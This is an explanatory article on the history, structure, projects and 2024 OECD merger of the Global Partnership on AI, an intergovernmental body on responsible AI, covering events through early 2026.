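# The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and its role in multilateral AI governance

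## What is the Global Partnership on AI, and why was it created?

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is an international body in which governments and outside experts work together on the responsible development and use of artificial intelligence. It has 46 member countries plus the European Union, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. The countries are the 38 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, together with Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. China is not a member. GPAI cannot make or enforce binding rules. Its members discuss AI policy, endorse reports and agree on a programme of work, and each government decides what to do with the results.

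Canada and France proposed GPAI in June 2018 as an AI equivalent of the United Nations' climate science panel. Fourteen countries and the EU launched it two years later in a looser form, with its secretariat at the OECD. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's AI work and kept the GPAI name.

In EU law, "GPAI" instead stands for general-purpose AI, meaning models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that can do many different tasks. The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on the companies that supply these models, and the "GPAI code of practice" explains how to meet them. The Global Partnership has no role in the Act or the code.

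### The OECD AI Principles and soft law

The OECD collects data on its members' economies, compares their policies and drafts standards for them. In May 2019 its member countries adopted a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, usually called the OECD AI Principles. The OECD describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Half of the text sets out values for anyone who builds or runs AI systems: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The other half advises governments to invest in research, support digital infrastructure for AI, help move AI from research into use, prepare workers for a changing labour market, and cooperate across borders. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

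The Trump administration also signed the principles. Pressman and Lashinsky (2019), in *Data Sheet—Trump’s Smart Move on Artificial Intelligence*, treated this as a rare case of Trump agreeing with other countries, and called the principles "mostly fluffy stuff". Their vagueness probably made signing easier, since a government gives up very little by endorsing accountability in general terms.

Texts of this kind are soft law, meaning that states endorse them but have no legal duty to follow them. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) uses a more exact definition from the scholars Abbott and Snidal, based on how precise the rules are, how strongly they oblige the parties, and whether they let a third party, such as a court, interpret and apply them. Hard law is strong on all three counts, so weakness on any one makes an agreement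 soft. The OECD AI Principles are weak on all three.

States often have good reasons to prefer soft law. It is quicker to negotiate, needs no ratification, requires states to give up little sovereignty and is easy to change when the subject changes. But Erdélyi and Goldsmith note that it puts less pressure on states to comply. They draw a similar distinction between formal organisations, which rest on a treaty or a similar legal act, and informal ones, which rest on a shared expectation among their members. GPAI began as an informal organisation, with a joint statement from its founders and no treaty. Writing a few weeks before the launch, Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought an international AI body should start informally because states did not yet understand the technology well enough to agree on binding rules. They expected more binding arrangements to become desirable later.

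### The proposal for a climate panel for AI

The idea for GPAI grew out of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) whose presidency rotates every year. Canada held the presidency in 2018 and put AI on the agenda. It had also committed C$125 million of public money to a national AI strategy, and in March 2018 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would spend €1.5 billion of public money on its own strategy over five years.

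Canada and France published the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018) on 7 June 2018, just before that year's G7 summit. The statement called for an "international study group" of government experts, joined by recognised experts from science, industry and civil society. The group "must be able to work independently" and would have a small permanent staff. It was to analyse the "scientific, technical and socioeconomic information" needed to understand how AI was developing and what its use would lead to.

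That last phrase closely follows the terms of reference of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. The IPCC does no research of its own. Scientists write assessments of the published literature, and governments approve the summaries line by line. This gives governments a common account of the evidence to use in their negotiations and leaves the choice of policy to them. The Canadian and French founders wanted the same division of labour for AI, with experts assessing the state of knowledge for governments.

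By December 2018 the study group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI). Its mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, was to produce "reports and assessments, at the request of its members" and to guide the development of AI policy. It would also follow AI work at the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN, and look for gaps. The suggested topics ranged from data and privacy to the future of work and the law.

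A draft of the organisation chart went further. The French government's *Groupe international d'experts en intelligence artificielle* proposed that an assembly of experts meet once a year to produce a report, and that participating countries undertake to take its findings into account and support them. That undertaking, which did not survive, would have given the experts grounds to expect governments' support, though it would not have been legally binding.

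The French side continued to compare the project to the climate panel for some time. Bertrand Pailhès, coordinator of France's national AI strategy, told members of parliament in September 2019 that the aim was an "IPCC of artificial intelligence" that would supply independent expertise to public debate (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d’intelligence artificielle*, 2019). A month later, the roboticist Malik Ghallab, who took part in the planning, said in CNRS Le Journal's *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable* that the IPCC had inspired the project, but that the new body would probably work differently, with a council of government representatives, a steering committee of experts and officials, and a secretariat relying on an organisation such as the OECD.

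The UN eventually created a body closer to the climate model, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its members by 117 votes to two. The United States voted against and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel has 40 members and presented its first annual report in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

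### Biarritz and the American objection

Canada and France meant to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, under the French presidency. In May they published a draft declaration of shared values and named the governments that had expressed interest: Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the EU (Government of Canada, *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use*, 2019). Together with Canada and France, these included every G7 country except the United States.

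The launch did not happen. In the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), the leaders only "acknowledge" the initiative, alongside "other related initiatives", and welcome the OECD's willingness to support their work on AI. Pailhès told the French parliament that Biarritz had produced an agreement to create the body, with the support of G7 members, but the support expressed in the published text is much weaker.

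The Trump administration was the holdout. It argued that the Canadian and French approach put too much weight on regulation and would hamper American innovation, according to WIC News' Associated Press story *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020). The same administration had signed the OECD AI Principles three months before Biarritz, and those also include human rights and fairness, so these values can hardly have been the main obstacle. Washington seems to have been more worried about a standing institution with a mandate to guide policy.

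The Biarritz text also contains the new name, the Global Partnership on AI. In Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), Andrew Wyckoff, who directed the OECD's science, technology and innovation department during the negotiations, writes that the name changed because the United States joined and the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. Wyckoff is the only source for this explanation, and neither the Biarritz text nor the founding statement gives a reason. The new name was in use nine months before the United States joined, so American membership could not have led to it, though the change may still have been a concession to Washington during the talks. Wyckoff's dates call for some care, as he also places the Canadian and French presidencies of the G7 in 2017 and 2018 instead of 2018 and 2019.

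Some outside observers worried about the panel's independence. In the month of the summit, *Nature* published *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), which called for supporting the group and protecting it from undue influence.

At a conference in Paris at the end of October 2019, Macron then announced that the OECD would house the secretariat and that two centres of expertise, in Paris and Montreal, would support the work. This sequence comes from FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, which reproduces the later launch announcement. Macron told the conference that governments had to be involved because "it is impossible to leave the floor to private players", or to governments that did not share "our common values".

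*France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (Science|Business, November 2019) reported that the talks had so far mainly involved French and Canadian officials. Japan had expressed interest in May but was not taking part. Its vice minister for innovation policy, Koichi Akaishi, said the idea was "not so clear for us at the moment" and wondered whether UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, might be a better choice because it has members all over the world.

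### Why the United States joined

The United States, which held the G7 presidency in 2020, changed its position at the end of May, citing China. The White House op-ed *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (27 May 2020) accused the Chinese Communist Party of using AI to find and punish critics of its pandemic response, and presented the partnership as a way for democracies to shape the technology first. Michael Kratsios, the government's chief technology officer, conceded that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but said this one mattered as a check on China's approach to AI, according to a Bloomberg story in the South China Morning Post, *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*.

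The United States was still refusing to join in 2019, when Chinese surveillance was already publicly known, so China cannot fully explain its later decision to join. Kratsios told the Associated Press that a year of negotiation and changes to the group's scope had also contributed. He said American negotiators had pushed hard to establish that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body".

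The documents support his claim that the scope changed. In 2018 the panel was to produce assessments "in order to guide AI policy development". The GPAI's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) still includes the aim of guiding the responsible development and use of AI, but the method is now to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied projects. The statement does not mention assessment reports, and it omits the French draft's commitment that governments would take the experts' findings into account.

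The G7's science and technology ministers agreed on 28 May 2020 to launch the partnership. The decision is one item in the G7's *Science and Technology Ministers' Declaration on COVID-19* (2020), which includes responding to the pandemic in GPAI's initial focus. The members founded GPAI on 15 June, though some news reports give 28 May as the launch date.

### The founding members and what they wanted

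GPAI's founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Of the fourteen countries, only India and Singapore were outside the OECD. In a joint statement, the founders committed to human rights, fundamental freedoms and "shared democratic values", as set out in the OECD Recommendation. In the same statement, they assigned GPAI's experts to four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

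According to Wyckoff, Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, and accepted the OECD mainly for its legal and administrative convenience. Their own statements support much of this. They insisted on independence in the 2018 text. Pailhès told parliament that France wanted Paris to lead in the field and that Canada had similar plans for Montreal. The Canadian minister Navdeep Bains described his country as "leading the broader international AI community" in partnership with France.

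Wyckoff also writes that both governments saw the panel as a check on a free-wheeling, pro-market American approach. This view does not appear in any joint text. On the French side, Pailhès came close to expressing it when he described AI as subject to very political influences from Asia and very commercial ones from North America, and wanted Europe to assert its own model. Wyckoff is the only source for the claim about Canada.

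According to Wyckoff, the United States wanted to influence how GPAI developed, build a coalition that would isolate China, and keep the work close to the OECD. The US government's public statements confirm its concern about China, though they do not use the word "isolate". Observers elsewhere interpreted the membership the same way. On the day of the launch, The Quint, an Indian news site, remarked on China's absence.

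Only Wyckoff reports that the United States backed the OECD as host so that the new body would coordinate closely with the OECD's existing AI work, and suggested the OECD AI Principles as the foundation. He was well placed to know, but he was also a senior official at the OECD, which got the secretariat. The plan to use the OECD was public by October 2019, seven months before the United States joined, so American support may have strengthened a choice that Canada and France had already made for practical reasons.

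The founding statement was a compromise between the two sides. It placed the secretariat at the OECD, where the United States was a member and the AI Principles already existed. The centres in Montreal and Paris would support the experts' projects and plan their annual meeting. On the day of the launch, the OECD (2020) announced that it would settle the arrangements for hosting the secretariat "in the coming days".

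## How did GPAI work from 2020 to 2024, and what did its experts produce?

GPAI's founders divided it between governments, which made the decisions, and outside experts, who proposed and supervised research projects. A secretariat at the OECD served the governments, and the centres in Montreal and Paris served the experts. A steering committee of officials and experts connected the two sides. GPAI (2020) presented an organisation chart with all these parts in November 2020, and they stayed in place, with some changes to the rules, until the merger of July 2024.

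### Who decided what

The Council, made up of a minister or deputy minister from each member, had the final say. In Tokyo in November 2022 it approved new rules, GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), under which it met in two forms. The Ministerial Council met once a year, admitted new members and approved the themes for research. The Executive Council, made up of working-level officials, met three times a year and held most of the practical powers. It appointed the experts, approved each year's projects and assigned working groups to centres. Members voted only if one of them objected, and decisions then generally needed a two-thirds majority. The chair changed every year, and the country holding it normally hosted that year's summit.

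All the experts belonged to the Multistakeholder Experts Group, which elected its own chair and wrote an annual report. According to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), the group had 100 to 150 members from science, industry, civil society, trade unions, international organisations and governments. They served for three years as individuals, without pay, and GPAI expected them to work six to eight hours a month, or about two working weeks a year. That is enough time to choose a subject and comment on drafts but not to do much research, so institutes and consultants did a lot of the work under contract.

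Governments had a large say in who became an expert. Each member could nominate up to three people. From 2021, people could also nominate themselves, and GPAI accepted the first 15 that year. The 2022 rules capped the total at six experts per member, so government nominees could fill half the places. The Executive Council made every appointment on the Steering Committee's recommendation. Experts did not have to come from member countries.

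The Steering Committee had five government and six non-government seats in 2021, and six of each under the 2022 rules. The non-government seats went to the chair of the experts' group and one person each from science, industry, civil society, the labour movement and international organisations. A decision by the full committee of 12 needed eight votes, so each side needed at least two votes from the other to pass one. This balance had limited importance because the committee only drew up the annual work plan, and the Executive Council, where the experts had no vote, approved it.

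The secretariat organised meetings, handled membership applications and kept the governments informed, but under the rules it could not take part in the experts' technical work. The OECD was also a permanent observer and could attend every meeting, but each GPAI publication had to carry a notice saying that GPAI was separate from the OECD and that the publication did not represent the OECD's views.

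The rules also kept the limits that the United States had negotiated before joining. GPAI was to concentrate on applying AI and putting the OECD AI Principles into practice, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and it could not work on national defence. The 2022 rules again borrowed language from the IPCC, giving GPAI the job of assessing scientific, technical and socio-economic information about AI's effects and "options for adaptation and mitigation", a phrase in the IPCC's mandate. But they left out the IPCC's procedure of line-by-line approval. Ministers were to "welcome" and discuss the experts' annual report, and had no duty to act on it.

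### The centres and their money

Members funded the secretariat through equal voluntary contributions. None of that money went to the centres, which OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* describes as nationally funded.

The governments of Canada and Quebec set up the Montreal centre, a non-profit known by its French initials, CEIMIA. It supported the working groups on responsible AI and data governance. The British government lent an official to help establish it, according to *International collaboration on AI and data governance*, a March 2022 speech by Chris Philp, then technology minister. In Paris, Inria, France's national research institute for computing, housed the centre for the other two groups, on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. In December 2023, only about seven months before the merger, members appointed a third centre, at Japan's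 National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) in Tokyo, to support work on generative AI, according to CEIMIA's *Activity Report*.

A centre typically gave a project a little seed money and then looked for someone to fund further work. The 2022 rules also provided for a common pool of seed money under the secretariat, once the Executive Council had agreed on procedures. Governments and other donors could support single projects through a centre. If the sums were significant, the centre had to tell the members in advance, and any one member could stop the arrangement by objecting, a veto that members did not have over ordinary Council decisions.

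The system let projects start quickly, but their size depended on which governments were willing to pay. It also gave the host countries their own stake in the projects. One of the Montreal centre's five strategic objectives was to showcase AI work in Quebec and the rest of Canada, and 56% of the projects it supported had Canadian participants. Critics later complained that Canada and France controlled GPAI's work.

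### From a concept note to nine publications

The data justice project is an example of how an idea moved through this system. Data justice is a field of research on who gains and who loses when organisations collect and use data about people. It covers poverty, discrimination and unequal power between countries, as well as privacy.

The idea came from Research ICT Africa, a policy institute in South Africa, which was not a GPAI member. Its director, Alison Gillwald, had joined the data governance group and wrote a concept note with her staff. The group chose it as one of two themes for a multi-year research programme, according to Research ICT Africa's *RIA joins the global partnership on artificial intelligence*. Gillwald led the project with Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University.

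In 2021 the group invited bids for a critical review of the literature and a set of preliminary guides, as the OECD announced on its AI website. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, won the contract. The Montreal centre supplied the seed money, and the British government's Office for AI then added much more. Philp put the British contribution at £1 million for data justice and the group's other theme, data trusts, combined. The Montreal centre's total for both themes up to March 2024 is C$3.3 million. At the time of the speech, £1 million was worth roughly C$1.7 million, so later grants probably account for the rest.

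British funding allowed the Turing to pay for research abroad. It sought partners through an open call, which closed on 6 October 2021 according to Research ICT Africa's *Call for research proposals on data justice* (2021). It chose 12 organisations in Africa, Asia, Oceania and Latin America. The project included more than 120 interviews and 12 workshops, according to AI Standards Hub's *Advancing data justice*. Several partners, such as ITS Rio and Internet Bolivia, already specialised in digital policy, so the research probably captured the views of people close to the subject better than those of the wider public.

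The team brought an interim report, the Alan Turing Institute's *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2021), to the Paris summit that November. It argued that earlier work on data ethics had dealt mainly with privacy, security and individual rights. The first data justice researchers had widened the subject to inequality and exploitation, but most were Western academics, and they concentrated on surveillance and the economics of data. The Turing team wanted to add the effects of colonial history and non-Western ideas such as Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people's relationships with others make them who they are. It organised the field under six headings: power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge.

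The guides were to turn these headings into questions for policymakers, developers and affected communities. Under equity, for example, developers would have to consider whether a dataset represents the population it describes. The access heading also covered research partnerships between rich and poor countries. Sharing data and computing power is not enough if only one side has the skills to use them, so the richer partner should also help to build those skills.

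Leslie, Katell and colleagues completed the literature review, *Advancing data justice research and practice*, in March 2022. CEIMIA's *Data for Artificial Intelligence* lists nine publications from that year, including the review, three guides, two primers and a collection of case studies. Gillwald, Murdick and the two chairs of the data governance group, Jeni Tennison and Maja Bogataj Jančič, supervised the guide for policymakers. Neither the review nor the interim report was presented as the view of GPAI or its members.

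The rules of November 2022 required projects to follow a similar route. A working group proposed projects, the Steering Committee put them into a work plan, and the Executive Council approved it. At least three experts led each project, and all of them had to approve the final text. Governments could comment on drafts, but the experts alone were responsible for what they published. Ministers therefore had much more control over which subjects GPAI studied than over what its experts wrote.

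### Data governance

The data governance group studied how to make data available for AI without harming the people it describes. Its other main theme was data trusts, a proposed practical way to do this. A data trust manages data for a group of people, who can jointly set terms for its use instead of each accepting or refusing requests alone. Aapti and the Open Data Institute, research organisations from India and Britain, studied the idea for GPAI between August and October 2021 through a literature review, a survey and case studies. They argued that people with no say over their data tend to withdraw their consent, which makes the data unavailable for useful research as well.

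The next stage tested whether data trusts could help with climate change. The team consulted more than 50 organisations and examined three cases, as Philp described them. In London, cyclists could pool their journey data to help planners decide where to invest. In India, small farmers could build datasets suited to local growing conditions. In Peru, indigenous communities could control data about people displaced by climate change. The team produced a feasibility study and a roadmap for setting up such trusts.

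By 2023 the work had become broader and more cautious. According to *2023 GPAI Summit* (Le Peuch, 2024), the Montreal centre's researchers mapped the data available on climate migration around Lake Chad, then designed a tool that any organisation could use to check how well it governs data. A self-assessment tool is much easier to adopt than a new kind of institution, but it gives less power to the people whose data is used.

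The group's most technical project dealt with privacy-enhancing technologies, which let researchers analyse data without seeing the sensitive records in it. With Singapore's media and technology regulator and Nanyang Technological University, the group reran an existing pandemic model on protected data to test whether the protection distorted the results. Le Peuch reported that the aggregate results were nearly identical to those from the original data. This is useful to health authorities that want to share data across borders, though it does not show that the method works equally well for small groups of patients. Singapore contributed C$1.5 million.

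### Responsible AI

The responsible AI group worked on the gap between principles and practice. Its first call for bids closed on 20 September 2020, about three months after the launch, according to ORSNZ's *Two Funded Reviews of AI Initiatives* (2020), a notice to operations researchers in New Zealand. The group later planned its projects over three years, with the first for defining the problem, the second for studying it in more depth, and the third for finding partners and putting the results to use, according to OECD's *Responsible AI Working Group Report*.

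The group's early work included a report on AI and climate change with recommendations for governments, which it presented at the UN climate conference in Glasgow in 2021. Its social media project covered recommendation algorithms, content moderation and the spread of AI-generated material in 2023. The project led to a proposal on detecting AI-generated content and a study of political hate speech during two Indian elections. According to the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI*, the study's main suggestion was to use semi-public data to train systems that recognise hate speech, instead of relying on data that only social media companies hold. This could make it easier for outsiders to check how platforms moderate content.

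A temporary subgroup on pandemic response worked alongside the group. The group later found that combining several COVID-19 models produced more accurate forecasts than using them individually.

The project Scaling Responsible AI Solutions paired small teams of AI developers with expert mentors for several months to help them expand their systems responsibly. An AI system that works acceptably in one place can cause new problems as it expands, because its new users may differ from the people in its training data or live under laws and customs that its designers did not consider. Small teams that try to address these problems can fall behind less careful competitors. Each team in the project identified its main obstacles to responsible growth and worked out a plan with its mentors for dealing with them.

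Five teams completed the first round in 2023. The second round, in 2024, had 21 teams from 11 countries (Howson, 2024, *Scaling Responsible AI Solutions*). Thirteen were in a separate African track funded by Canada's International Development Research Centre. Their projects included a chatbot to encourage HIV testing among young Kenyans, a system for weighing fish without disturbing them, and one for managing conflicts between people and wild animals.

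Howson found several recurring difficulties. Teams in poorer countries had less access to data, computing power and technical skills, and often worked under less developed regulation. People involved in the projects generally knew about privacy and accuracy but were less familiar with cultural fit, possible rights violations and environmental sustainability. Howson also found too much reliance on technical fixes, which do not settle social or political questions about how a system should work in a particular place. The recommendations were for developers, policymakers, funders and outside auditors.

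These observations come from teams that had applied for help, so they may not hold for AI developers in general. They also do not show how the same teams would have done without mentors, so they are more useful for identifying obstacles than for measuring the programme's value. The programme's report came out in November 2024, after the merger, and members did not approve it. The published version still has a drafting note where a footnote on GPAI's structure should be, which suggests that the final checks were light.

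### Work, innovation and commercialisation

The two groups that the Paris centre supported worked on subjects already covered by the OECD AI Principles' advice to governments. The future of work group dealt with AI's effects on jobs and working conditions. The principles recommend training throughout working life, support for people who lose their jobs, and "social dialogue", which usually means talks between governments, employers and unions. Some of GPAI's experts came from unions, which was an advantage over a body made up only of officials.

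The innovation and commercialisation group dealt with the step from research to working products. For this step, under the principles, governments should adapt their rules and provide controlled environments where developers can test systems before using them widely.

One project built on earlier work by the groups on innovation, responsible AI and data governance. It concerned "co-generated" data, which several parties create together. For example, both the farmer and the manufacturer contribute to the data a modern tractor produces, and it is often unclear who may use or sell that data. Generative AI makes the problem harder, because a developer can train a model on such data without dealing with everyone who helped to produce it. Le Peuch reported that the experts were studying what rights each party has and planned to publish guiding principles in 2024.

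In September 2023 the two centres also tried a new way of choosing projects. They brought 19 GPAI experts and 59 government representatives from 18 countries to Montreal for a two-day workshop on generative AI and the environment, where participants drew up a list of projects with outline work plans. This let officials help shape proposals from the start, instead of waiting for a work plan to reach the Executive Council.

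### The scale of the effort

The best available figures come from CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, and cover only its own work. It reported 28 projects with 50 outputs from its start in 2021 to March 2024, and classed 34 of the outputs as practical applications. It also reported putting more than C$3.5 million of seed money into the projects and raising more than C$7.7 million from others, an average of about C$400,000 per project, including about C$125,000 in seed money. These totals include projects the centre ran outside GPAI, such as one on making French-language culture easier to find online, so spending on GPAI's own projects was lower.

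The outside money came from a few sources. The contributions the centre lists add up to about C$8.6 million, somewhat more than its headline figure. Britain gave C$5.4 million of this, or 63%, for data justice, data trusts and a database to support the move to net-zero emissions. Singapore was the next largest source. Most of GPAI's 29 members at the time are not listed among the large contributors.

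The centre also counted 203 international partnerships, 35 of them with organisations in low- and middle-income countries. It defined a partnership as a contribution of money or other resources to a project. CEIMIA's undated *About us* page gives only 44 international and national partners. The page may be older than the count of 203, or the centre may have counted the same organisation once for each project it joined.

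## Why did GPAI merge with the OECD's AI work, and what does it do now?

GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work after its members failed to agree on a new arrangement for their secretariat. The OECD hosted the secretariat under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Members spent part of that year negotiating a replacement. When the talks failed, they backed a six-month extension, until 30 June 2024, so they had time to decide what GPAI should become.

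This account comes from the merger's concept note, which GPAI (2024) completed four days before the extension ran out. The note does not include what the parties disagreed about. GPAI's secretariat wrote it, and the secretariat's staff had an interest in the outcome because the OECD hosted them, but governments revised the text several times before approving it.

At the December 2023 summit, ministers welcomed a proposal from GPAI's chair for a small working group on the body's future. Eighteen members joined at first, and the group met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it presented two options to the Executive Council, which is made up of working-level officials. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The council chose the joint body at the same meeting.

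### The case for each option

The main argument for leaving the OECD was independence. In New Delhi in December 2023, ministers promised to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity", and GPAI (2024) repeated the phrase seven months later in the declaration announcing the merger. A separate secretariat would have fitted that promise better. Countries outside the OECD, such as India, would not have had to work under rules written by OECD members, and the experts could have kept control of their own publications.

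But members would have had less than four months to find a new host, recruit staff and settle the funding, and they had just failed to renew an existing arrangement.

A merger would also end much of the duplication between GPAI and the OECD. The OECD had launched a network of AI experts, ONE AI, in 2020, and in March 2022 it created a working party of governments on AI governance, known as AIGO, according to the OECD. Most GPAI countries were also OECD members, so they were sending people to two sets of meetings run from the same organisation. The concept note argued that a single secretariat would cost less. It also noted that OECD rules would cover the financing, so members would not need another memorandum, which they had been unable to negotiate.

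In return, members wanted assurances that GPAI would keep its name, include a wide range of countries and continue to work closely with the experts and the centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo. When the Executive Council approved a draft on 4 June, it asked for more detail on the centres' role. One government, unnamed in the note, then asked for clearer wording on equal treatment and control of the budget. The final version went to ministers with a deadline of 28 June, and silence counted as approval. They announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July.

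### How the merged body works

The Plenary, in which every member has a seat, does most of the governing. It meets at least twice a year, adopts the work programme, approves reports and admits new members. Business, trade unions, civil society, the technical community, the three centres and the heads of the expert working groups can join the discussions but not the decisions. Decisions now require consensus, so any government can block a report or a new member, whereas the old Council could settle a dispute by a two-thirds vote.

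A smaller Steering Group prepares proposals between Plenary meetings but cannot make decisions. Experts and the centres sit on it with governments and can suggest projects. For the rest of 2024, it combined the steering bodies of GPAI and AIGO, which gave seats to 15 countries and the EU. Two of the 15 countries, India and Serbia, were outside the OECD, about the same proportion as in the full membership.

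The Council, made up of ministers, gives general direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions. The concept note envisaged a meeting every year, with a declaration each time. The regular budget does not cover these meetings, and the chairing country is expected to pay for them.

All members take part on an "equal footing", with the same rights in every discussion and decision whether or not they belong to the OECD. Their citizens were also to have the right to apply for jobs in the secretariat. However, GPAI works under OECD rules of procedure, and its budget is part of the overall OECD budget, which OECD countries adopt. Members outside the OECD, such as India and Singapore, therefore do not have an equal say in the organisation that runs GPAI.

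GPAI's Multistakeholder Experts Group and ONE AI became a single expert community, which now has over 500 members, according to the OECD. Governments nominate experts, the secretariat can invite others, and members don't serve fixed terms.

The experts gained colleagues but lost some control over what appears under GPAI's name. Before the merger, they alone approved their publications, and the secretariat had to stay out of technical work. Now the secretariat drafts an outline with the experts, presents it to the Steering Group and the Plenary, and then develops the full report in consultation with the experts. The report can carry the GPAI and OECD logos only after the Plenary approves it. Governments may be more willing to use a report they have approved, but the need for consensus makes it harder to publish anything one of them dislikes.

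Experts and centres can still run their own projects under a separate "affiliated" brand, with a logo that shows a link to GPAI without implying the Plenary's approval. They must first inform the members, who have three weeks to comment. Under the concept note, members have no explicit veto over these projects, and the projects get no money from the partnership's budget.

CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités*, the Montreal centre's report for the year to March 2025, presents this split as a strength. The OECD coordinates policy projects that governments agree on, and the centres use the affiliated brand for more exploratory, practical work.

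### Members and fees

GPAI had 28 member countries before the merger. Of these, 22 were also OECD members, and the other six were Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The OECD's 16 remaining members joined automatically, bringing the total to 44. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, raising it to 46. These figures exclude the EU, which is also a member, although CEIMIA counts it among the 44.

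Before the merger, each member's contribution to the secretariat was €54,000 a year, which raised about €1.6 million if all 29 members paid. OECD countries now pay through the organisation's core budget, and the eight members outside the OECD pay €20,000 each, or €160,000 in total. The core budget must therefore cover almost all of the cost.

A country that wants to join must adhere to the OECD AI Principles and show that it can nominate knowledgeable experts. It must also have played an active part in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights", at home and abroad. Existing members decide whether to admit it by consensus. The admission of Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, is hard to reconcile with the "shared democratic values" GPAI's founders committed to. Members seem to have given more weight to its engagement with AI policy, or to the benefits of a broader membership.

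### The Belgrade declaration

The merged body held its first Plenary in Paris in November 2024. The draft work plan for 2025 contained around 20 projects, but the Plenary postponed a decision on it because some OECD countries raised concerns about how members would adopt the plan and when the work would take place, according to the Tokyo centre in NICT's *Report on Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2024).

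Ministers and senior officials met in Belgrade three weeks later, on 4 December. Their declaration confirmed GPAI as the body's official name, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty" (GPAI, 2024). It also listed subjects for future work, including employment, intellectual property, agriculture and biotechnology, but set no deadlines or targets.

The main recorded disagreement concerned UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a non-binding text from 2021. In July, GPAI's ministers had reaffirmed their commitment to both the Recommendation and the OECD AI Principles. In Belgrade, one participant suggested mentioning the Recommendation again in the declaration. The chair replied that members were "not fully aligned" and proposed keeping to the negotiated draft, according to GPAI's summary record (2024). The declaration therefore omits the Recommendation.

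The record does not identify the opponents or their reasons. The objection may have come from one of the sixteen countries that had joined since July, or an older member may have changed its mind. The consensus rule made it easy to keep out a reference that ministers had accepted five months earlier. UNESCO had a representative at the meeting, and the chair stressed that GPAI would continue to work with it.

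### What happened to the Bratislava summit

Serbia and Slovakia shared the chair in 2025, and ministers agreed in Belgrade to meet next in Bratislava. By May, Slovakia had told other EU governments that it would host a GPAI summit on 25 and 26 November, with a ministerial Council and a "Bratislava Declaration" setting directions for 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2025).

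The Council meeting almost certainly did not take place. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists nothing after the Belgrade meeting. The Plenary met in Paris from 12 to 14 November, and the Tokyo centre's account, NICT's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025), does not mention a ministerial meeting two weeks later.

Bratislava did host a large AI event on the planned dates, but its main subject was education. Slovakia's education ministry organised it with the OECD, according to *BratislavAI Forum 2025*, Ščepánová's (2025) report for the Slovak public broadcaster. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, says the event included a high-level summit on AI and a meeting of education ministers. Neither account mentions GPAI.

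In December 2025, MIRRI SR, the ministry that represented Slovakia in Belgrade, published a national AI plan, *Vízia AI pre Slovensko* (2025). The plan mentions Slovakia's GPAI membership but not a summit, and it describes a government under strong pressure to cut spending. The host pays for a Council meeting, so money is a possible explanation, but neither GPAI nor Slovakia appears to have given a reason publicly.

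### The 2026 Council and its projects

Ministers next met on 20 February 2026, more than 14 months after Belgrade. India hosted the meeting in New Delhi alongside its AI Impact Summit, and Singapore and South Korea chaired it. GPAI (2026) published a summary of the discussion instead of a declaration. A summary is easier to produce because governments do not have to negotiate and adopt every sentence. This summary still named the Belgrade declaration as the guide for GPAI's work, which is further evidence that ministers never adopted a declaration in Bratislava.

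The ministers praised the merger as a success and named their priorities:

- more data on national AI policies, computing power and investment;
- wider use of the Hiroshima reporting framework, under which companies describe how they manage AI risks;
- further analysis of AI agents and other new developments;
- more entries in a catalogue of tools for making AI trustworthy;
- a toolkit to help governments, including those outside GPAI, develop AI policy;
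- a study of AI's effects on agriculture and other sectors.

Several of these projects are services on the OECD's AI website, such as its policy database and its catalogue of tools. Much of GPAI's current work is the OECD's existing AI programme, with more governments helping to direct it. The AI policy toolkit is already online.
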